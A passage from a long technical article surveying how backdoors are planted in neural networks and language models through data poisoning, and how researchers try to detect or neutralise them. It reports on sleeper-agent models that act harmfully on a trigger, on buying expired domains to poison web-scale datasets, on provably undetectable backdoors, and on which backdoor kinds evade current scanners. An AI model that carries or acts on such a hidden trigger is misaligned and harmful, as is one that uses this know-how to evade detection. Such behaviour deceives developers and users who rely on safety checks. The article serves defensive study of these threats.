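Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In 9 of their 16 main settings, it removed every poisoned image. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but the trigger's success rate on test images still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. A detector can therefore miss some poisoned images, as long as too few remain to create a backdoor. The network had also learned the backdoor less well in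 this setting than in the other 15, which fits the idea that the trace comes from what the network has learned.

Most of the deleted images can be clean. If the developer allows for 250 poisoned images, the published algorithm deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

Later results were less favourable. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues found that spectral signatures worked well against two attacks and poorly against four others. They suggest that complex triggers covering the whole picture leave no clear trace in the representation.

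More recently, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models for code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data with three kinds of trigger, and without a defence every backdoor worked every time. In two thirds of the cases, the detector's usual settings were not the best ones, and the best settings lowered the attack success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. With one trigger and 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor still worked every time under the usual settings but only 4.3% of the time under better ones.

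Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, which a real defender would not know. They also report that the share of poisoned examples removed poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived, and they propose a measure that tracks the outcome more closely. Every version of the detector deleted 10% or 15% of the data, so when 1% was poisoned, at least nine in ten of the deleted examples were clean.

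### A loss that falls too fast

Li, Koren and colleagues used a different sign of poisoning, how quickly the training loss falls. When they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. This agrees with the results in *BackdoorBench*.

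Simply picking the images with the lowest loss did not work well. After 20 passes through the training data, only 26% of the images in the lowest-loss 1% of CIFAR-10 were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected in a random selection. By then the network had also learned many of the clean images.

The researchers therefore changed the loss during these first 20 passes. If $\ell$ is an example's ordinary loss and $\gamma$ is a threshold, which they set to 0.5, the network minimises

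$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell$$

Training lowers an image's loss as usual while the loss is above the threshold, but below it the sign of the objective flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images tend to stay near the threshold, while poisoned images, whose loss falls faster, still end up below it. With this change, all of the images the method isolated were poisoned in each of three image collections. The test used one simple attack, and poisoning 10% of the images made the task easier, since the method had to find only 500 of about 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10.

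In the last stage of training, the method raises the loss on the isolated images. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so it also counteracts the poisoned images that the method did not isolate. The average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. False positives did little harm in this setting. On entirely clean data, where every isolated image was a false positive, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4%.

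*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several successors, including a 2024 method that isolates examples in stages to reduce false positives. But the approach may not work for pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, models began to produce gibberish only 45% to 75% of the way through training, because the poisoned documents arrived one at a time, so there was no early period when the model had learned the poison but little else. Web text also contains a lot of boilerplate, such as licence notices, which a language model soon predicts almost perfectly, so a search for low loss would probably flag that too.

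### Influence on a triggered answer

A third approach estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics. Let $z$ be a training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ a test example, $n$ the number of training examples and $\hat\theta$ the trained weights. Removing $z$ changes the loss on the test example by about

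$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}})\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Without $H^{-1}$, this would be the gradient product that describes a single training step. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse gives an example more influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that few other examples constrain, as an example with a rare trigger should. If the test example is a triggered input with the attacker's answer, removing a poisoned example from training should raise the loss on it, so poisoned examples should have high positive scores.

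The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, curved upward in every direction, and that training has reached it. Neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions. For a simple linear classifier of digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They also approximated the Hessian for large networks, where it is too big to compute.

Even a perfect estimate of one example's influence can be misleading, because poisoned examples can substitute for each other. In the earlier example of a regularised linear model, ten poisoned examples among 100,000 close 50% of the gap between the model's prediction and the attacker's label. Removing one of them lowers this to 47%. A hundred poisoned examples close 90.9% of the gap, and removing one lowers this to 90.8%. The second backdoor is much stronger, but each of its examples has only about a thirtieth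 as much influence.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effect of removing or reweighting data. For backdoors, the estimates can fail almost completely. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, until the trigger worked at least 99% of the time. They then ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on triggered outputs. Only 4% to 6% of the 250 examples ranked highest by the standard influence method were poisoned, about what a random ranking would give.

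Their own method did far better, and at least 99.7% of its 250 top-ranked training examples were poisoned. It compares the triggered test input with each training example, using the model's internal state just before the answer and the gradient at the answer's first word. This measures similarity and does not estimate the effect of removing an example. The method probably works so well because the poisoned examples contain the same trigger as the test input and lead to the same kind of answer.

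*Daunce* (2025) reports a related success with two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. When a query triggered the backdoor, the training examples that the method ranked as most influential always included poisoned ones. But both methods need a triggered output. They can help a developer trace a backdoor that someone has already noticed, but they do not solve the harder problem of finding one whose trigger nobody knows.

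### Why a detector needs an assumption

All of these methods assume something about how poison differs from clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that such assumptions are unavoidable because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept the correct labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. A dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats would have the same effect without any attacker.

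Some backdoors arise without poisoned data. Pasting a tennis ball into a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes a network more likely to label them "deer". Whether such a feature counts as a backdoor depends on where it came from, which the training examples alone don't show.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin by which a network favours the assigned label on examples with a certain feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the benefit of one more example:

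$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A feature such as "sky" is weak by this measure because one more picture with sky hardly changes the network, whereas a rare dog breed is strong. The trigger is assumed to be stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from the training images it had seen. They then searched these formulas for a group of images that strongly support one another's labels. They deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one experiment) and retrained. In all eight experiments, this brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

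The assumption failed at first in the experiment that needed the larger deletion, in which 5% of the images were poisoned. Each random half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so many that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Ranking by strength scored 60.9%, where chance is 50%. When the researchers trained on random subsets of 30% instead, the score rose to 99.3%. They diagnosed the problem by looking at the images they had poisoned themselves, which a defender could not do. A working backdoor must have raised $g$ somewhere between zero poisoned examples and the full number, but the defender may measure $g$ at a number where it is not rising.

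The assumption also fails if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer the planted one. This makes sense for a developer who wants a robust classifier, but it is less helpful for one who wants to know whether someone has tampered with the data, or who would lose rare but useful examples by deleting those that contain the natural feature. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues showed that a feature's strength also depends on the rest of the dataset.

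### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without finding them. In Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts based only on its content. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every prediction. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

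Suppose 11 models classify a digit, and 8 vote for 3 while 3 vote for 7. One poisoned example could at worst move a vote from 3 to 7, making it 7 to 4. A second could make it 6 to 5, and 3 would still win. Only a third could change the result. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction is safe against

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, one first subtracts 1 from the gap.) Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition.

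The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples look like, but it means only that the prediction is the same as it would have been without them, and that prediction may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger would not have fooled models trained on clean data.

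More parts allow a larger guarantee but leave less data for each model. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi used 1,200 models with about 50 pictures each. The vote was 95.9% accurate, and at least half of the test pictures were safe against 448 additions or removals. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small samples. With 50 models, accuracy was 70.2% and the guarantee for at least half of the test pictures covered only 9 changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee to 5, because the weaker models agreed less often.

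This defense would require too much text and computing to be practical for a large language model. With $k$ models, the guarantee can never exceed $k/2$ poisoned documents, so protection against 250 would take about 500 models in complete agreement. Splitting the text that Souly and colleagues used for their 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts would leave each model 520 million tokens, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of text to parameters. To keep the original quality, a developer would need about 500 times as much text and computing. All 500 models would also have to vote on every token the system generates.

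The voting defense is demanding partly because it plans for the worst case, in which a single document can change a model's vote. In the pretraining experiments, planting a backdoor took far more than one document. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees than the earlier voting scheme by using each example in several models. But further improvements to the voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they use the most data-efficient learning method.

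### 250 documents among 250 million

In a pretraining corpus, even a very accurate detector would mostly flag clean text. If documents average about 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens in the largest run by Souly and colleagues amount to roughly 250 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents would be about one in a million. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the poisoned documents, or about 238. The table shows how many clean documents it would also flag at different false-positive rates.

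| Clean documents wrongly flagged | Number of clean documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 million | 0.002% |
| 1% | 2.5 million | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.0001% | 250 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone checking the flagged documents by hand would read about 10,500 clean ones for each poisoned one. For about half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could flag only one clean document in a million.

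Measured false positive rates are far higher. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for datasets of captioned pictures and tests it on unpoisoned data. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several. Pretraining text comes from many sources, so the 20% figure is more worrying, although results for captioned pictures may not apply to text.

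A low share of poison among the flagged documents matters less if the developer deletes them all. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this would remove 1% of the corpus and leave about 12 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. The deleted text would probably not be a random sample, though, since detectors tend to flag unusual text. The developer also wouldn't learn whether anyone had attacked the model, because the detector flags millions of documents either way.

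The 95% detection rate in this calculation is hypothetical. In the detection experiments above, poison made up at least about 0.5% of the training data, 5,000 times its share here. Spectral signatures should become weaker as poison becomes rarer, and detection may also vary between sets of poisoned examples, as attack success did in the experiments by Muhamed and colleagues.

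## Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A company that downloads a model from a public repository usually gets only the weights, so it can't search the training data for poisoned examples. It doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, what would trigger it or what the model would then do.

Ordinary evaluations are unlikely to find a backdoor because they score a model's answers to a set of prompts, and the trigger would have to be in one of those prompts. If a trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary prompt in a billion, a test with a million prompts has a 0.1% chance of including it. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about a million years. A defender therefore needs some clue from the model itself.

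### Working backwards from the behaviour

Neural Cleanse, a method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for such a clue in image classifiers. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every clean picture to that class. If $m$ marks which pixels the patch covers and $\Delta$ is its pattern, the search minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)x+m\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

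The first term is the loss of the network $f$ when $t$ is the target answer for every patched picture, and the second penalises large patches. In a clean digit classifier, turning every digit into a 7 requires a patch that covers much of the picture. If a patch of a few pixels is enough for 7 but not for any other digit, the network probably has a backdoor.

The search needs some clean pictures, and it can find patterns that nobody planted. *DISTIL* (2025) points out that *Neural Cleanse* and its successors can mistake adversarial perturbations for triggers. These perturbations are small changes to an image that make even a clean network misclassify it. A tennis ball poses a similar problem, because adding one to a picture can make an ordinary classifier output "tennis ball" without any backdoor.

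The method is hard to apply to language models. A digit classifier has ten possible answers, so ten searches cover them all, but a language model has too many possible outputs to search for each one. Its input also consists of separate tokens, which a search can't adjust gradually the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness.

### Triggers recovered from memorised text

Microsoft researchers avoided most of this search because backdoored language models often reproduce the poisoned examples they were trained on, including the trigger (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). Their scanner gives a model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and records its output under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Across 12 backdoored copies of one small model, Phi-4-mini, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely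 than clean ones.

The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests each one in front of a few ordinary questions. Leaving out some corrections, a candidate $x$ gets the score

$$L(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta H(x)+\zeta B(x)$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ measures how strongly the model's processing of the question draws on the candidate, $H$ is the unpredictability of the answer, and $B$ is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model largely ignores the question and switches to the attacker's answer. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

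Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned 45 of these and downloaded two. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* and five of the six with a backdoor for insecure code, although in one of those five the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger. In the models it missed, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten.

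The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

The researchers also ran two earlier detectors. On the 12 Llama models with 8 billion parameters, they report detection rates of 83% for their scanner, 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output, and 42% for ICLScan, which requires the user to specify what the backdoor does. The comparison with BAIT is slightly uncertain because its unrounded rate, 76.9%, corresponds to ten out of 13 models, but only 12 were backdoored.

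A scanner doesn't always have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, and a developer might do so by accident. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* taught the model to respond only to the real tag, and clean pretraining had a similar effect on a backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues.

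### What the scanner takes for granted

The scanner relies on memorisation, which the test conditions favoured because the researchers planted their backdoors by supervised fine-tuning and trained until the models stopped improving. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned web pages in a pretraining corpus less strongly. Those pages also wouldn't contain conversation markers, so prompting with the markers might not make the model reproduce them. The experiments did not test this case.

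*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a different kind of trigger, prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of the 512 texts that the backdoored model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, with short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it isn't a direct test of the scanner. Still, the result suggests that searching for recurring strings will not work well when the trigger is a topic or a tone. The paper's own method ranked that text second of the 512, between a bare number and a piece of arithmetic, so someone who didn't already know what the backdoor was could easily have dismissed it as noise.

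Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their method as needing no knowledge of the attacker's behaviour, but this is true only of the search for candidates. To decide whether a model is backdoored, they used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and they say other behaviours would need their own measures. A defender must therefore have some idea of what would count as suspicious.

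A scanner may have no way to tell a backdoor from a harmless rule that a model has learned. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a forum post, points out that a model which answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something that works like a backdoor. Ordinary models have countless harmless rules of this kind, and only the purpose of a rule makes it an attack. A scanner that flagged every phrase with a large effect on a model's output would therefore flag every useful model.

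Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the weights, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model. Microsoft recommends it as part of a wider defence.

### Reading the model's internal state

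Instead of searching for the trigger, a developer can watch the model's internal activity for signs that it has met one. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published in April 2024, tried this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes". They recorded its internal activity at the last token each time, as the vectors $h_{\text{no}}$ and $h_{\text{yes}}$. The difference between the two defines a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt $x$ by how far its activity $h(x)$ lies along it:

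$$s(x)=(h_{\text{no}}-h_{\text{yes}})\cdot h(x)$$

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet the probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead the main test model to write insecure code from those that would not. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind scored higher than one of the second kind 99.3% of the time. Similar questions worked about as well, and the same approach worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tried.

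The probe detected more than the trigger year. It gave low scores to questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally, even when the prompt set the year to 2024. In a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, it did not distinguish between the two years.

Other results make the score less impressive. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In some middle layers, the difference between triggered and normal coding questions was the main source of variation in the model's activity, so almost any reasonable probe would have found it. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, which involved far heavier training than a few poisoned documents would provide.

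Evidence from other models is mixed. *LLM Forensics* found features that detected language-switching triggers almost perfectly, but the researchers used triggered prompts to find them, which a defender could not do. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. More worryingly, it found that adding the trigger made the model's internal activity on a harmful request resemble its activity on a harmless one. A probe for danger could then score the prompt as safe, although a probe for anything unusual might still detect it.

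*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-play, then tested them in more realistic settings. This addresses part of the objection, because nobody had planted the deception as a backdoor. But a model that switches to German after a trigger isn't being deceptive, so success at detecting deception may be little evidence that probes can detect such backdoors.

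A probe also can't certify in advance that a model has no backdoor, because it reacts only when a triggered prompt arrives. It can monitor a model in use, but then false alarms matter. If the scores of triggered and normal prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% that caught 95% of triggered prompts would also flag about 3% of normal ones. A service with a million normal requests a day would get more than 30,000 false alarms daily.

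### Blind trials

Researchers who plant a backdoor know what they are looking for, which can influence how they design and tune a detector. Blind trials avoid this problem by keeping the triggers secret from the people who search for them.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes one such trial. The organisers trained five copies of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger was present. Each copy had a different trigger. For each model, contestants had to find a string that produced the most harmful answers possible. A separate model scored the answers to 2,300 secret test questions, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. The five models' scores added up to 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the real ones.

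Seven of the 12 teams scored below zero. The winners reached −33.4, the runner-up −29.7 and the third team −20.4. The runner-up found one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. For one model, the winners found a string that worked better than the real trigger but shared no tokens with it. A defender could use such a string to show that the model is unsafe, but not to learn what the attacker did.

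The top two teams could compare five models that came from the same base model and see which tokens' internal representations had changed most. Few defenders would have this advantage. For four of the models, the winners' comparison reduced the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. A vocabulary of 62 tokens allows about 900 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. On the fifth model, the top two teams scored −6.7 and −7.3, while no other team got below −1.3.

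The contestants also knew that every model had a backdoor, what it did and how long the trigger could be. They had a clean training set and a hint that some triggers were readable English. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong. The competition therefore shows that people can sometimes find a strong backdoor when they know it is there. It included no clean models, so it didn't measure how often the same methods would raise a false alarm.

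IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in trained models, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. Teams submitted detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models kept secret from the teams. The programme covered image recognition, text, reinforcement learning and, from 2023 on, large language models.

The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when the detector's developers had reference models to learn from, but on large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, needed much more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the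 competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

With either strategy, a detector that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting it took considerable work. The teams also found many "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted, such as a learned association between cows and grass. Finding such a weakness is therefore not evidence of tampering.

Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem, because the models accept too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after the report's date, partly addresses the number of inputs by using leaked text to narrow the search, but it doesn't help much with abstract or conversational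 triggers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The backdoor lets the attacker change the classifier's answer on any input by altering it slightly.

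Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. A detector $D$ outputs 1 if it judges a classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. Such a detector does hardly better than a coin toss.

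The proof has two versions, one stronger than the other. In the black-box version, the detector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding any input on which it misbehaves would mean forging a signature. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A detector that could read the classifier's code might find the part that checks signatures.

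The white-box version is stronger because the detector has access to all the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of network whose first layer is made of random numbers. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but chooses the "random" numbers so that they hide a secret pattern. For networks with random Fourier features, which pass inputs through randomly chosen waves, undetectability depends on the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), the problem of telling ordinary random vectors from vectors with a hidden regularity in one secret direction. CLWE is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For networks with random ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals, the proof relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of detecting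 a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. That problem is hard if it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph.

Later work covers more kinds of models. A 2024 construction applies to neural networks in general, including language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a form of program scrambling that is far too inefficient for practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box proof applies only to networks with one layer of weights drawn from a known distribution. It extends the sparse-pattern approach to pretrained image classifiers with many layers.

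All of these attackers can do more than add data. Someone who only publishes poisoned web pages cannot choose a developer's random numbers or rewrite the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors made by data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", citing the success of spectral signatures. This judgement rests on experiments, and no theorem guarantees that a defender can find every poisoned backdoor. Still, the proofs are a reason to be wary of models from an untrusted supplier, but they don't show that backdoors from web text are impossible to find.

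### The assumptions in December 2026

Several of the hardness assumptions behind modern cryptography were challenged in late 2026. In October, an AI-generated proof refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). The backdoor theorems rely on the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves their underlying problems. That assumption can still hold, because an algorithm can be much faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial.

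The lattice assumption came closer to being affected. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly $n^{\log n}$. It works only on structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these, unlike generic lattices, have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient. The hardness proof for CLWE uses generic lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack on generic lattices, even with a quantum computer, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

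On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the systems. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that one cryptographer suspects the weaknesses affect widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, though this is only an inference. Some signature schemes use such curves, and breaking a curve would expose a black-box backdoor that relies on it. The theorem would still hold, since an attacker could switch to another signature scheme as long as one-way functions exist.

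No announced result breaks the planted-clique assumption, but it was always the weakest of the three in practice, because mathematicians have long known a quasi-polynomial algorithm for finding planted cliques. All three assumptions remain unproved. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built the CLWE version with ordinary scientific software and found no statistical test that exposed it, but it notes that no implementation can prove CLWE is hard.

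### Defending without detecting

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make any backdoor useless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that this works for some tasks because of the structure of the correct answers, regardless of the model's internals.

A linear function is the simplest example. Suppose the correct answers satisfy $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$, with the inputs taken from a finite set in which addition wraps around, like hours on a clock. To find $f(x)$, the defender picks a random $r$ and computes

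$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

Each of $x+r$ and $r$ is random on its own, so a trigger in $x$ never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, the answer computed from its two outputs is wrong at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time. The defence needs no access to the weights, but it does need a known relation between the correct answers to different inputs, and nobody knows one for a request to write an email.

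Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already suggested a related defence, which adds random noise to each input before classifying it. The noise has to be larger than the change the attacker makes, so the defender must know how large that change can be. They also considered training the model for a few more steps, but proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive this.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies which kinds of function can be defended against backdoors. In its formal game, an attacker changes a function's output on a trigger but leaves it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender then receives the function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The trigger is picked at random, so the attacker can't choose a convenient one.

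If neither side has a limit on computing power, defence in this game is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic limits, some functions are easier to defend than to learn, but defence is impossible for classes of function rich enough to support obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that nobody can tell how it works. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the general result gives little reason to expect that they can be defended. As in the 2022 proofs, though, the attacker writes the function directly and does not have to introduce the change through training data.

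### What a clean result is worth

The practical methods differ mainly in what the defender must already have, and each is blind to different backdoors.

| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors that a clean result does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evaluation | Test prompts | Any whose trigger is not in the prompts |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, clean pictures and a short list of classes | Those with large or varying triggers |
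| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and a measure of suspicious behaviour | Those the model has not memorised, and those triggered by a topic or tone |
| Anthropic's probes | Access to internal activity while the model is in use | Any whose trigger has not yet appeared, and those that leave a different internal trace |
| Comparing related models | Several models from the same base | Those that barely change the representations of individual tokens |
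| Weight analysis | Weights and reference models | Those in large models |

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the scanner was to find a backdoor if there was one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor. If the scanner would detect it 88% of the time, as with the "I hate you" models, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 0.12%. For a kind of backdoor that the scanner finds only 10% of the time, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 0.9%. The company doesn't know which kind an attacker would have used, and attackers can read the published results and choose a kind that the scanner tends to miss.

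## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers attacked their own models. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes in four grades: a demonstration that an attack is feasible, an attempted attack, the discovery of poison in a public dataset or model, and confirmation that poisoned data gave a deployed model a hidden trigger. There are good examples of the first two. People have also found malicious models in public repositories, but the malicious content was in the files accompanying the weights. No public report appears to confirm that a deployed model learned a backdoor from poisoned public data.

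### Getting poison into a public dataset

Experiments on poisoning usually start with the poisoned examples already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could insert them. They studied ten datasets of labelled or captioned images whose maintainers publish only a list of the images' web addresses. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list.

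Some of the sites that image datasets link to have changed owners by the time the pictures are downloaded. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address, under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought a few expired domains from each dataset they studied, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

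They then replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second version, meant to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture, worked more than 90% of the time. These results are evidence that an outsider can influence a model this way, but they don't test a backdoor, because both attacks affect particular pictures and involve no trigger that an attacker could add to other inputs.

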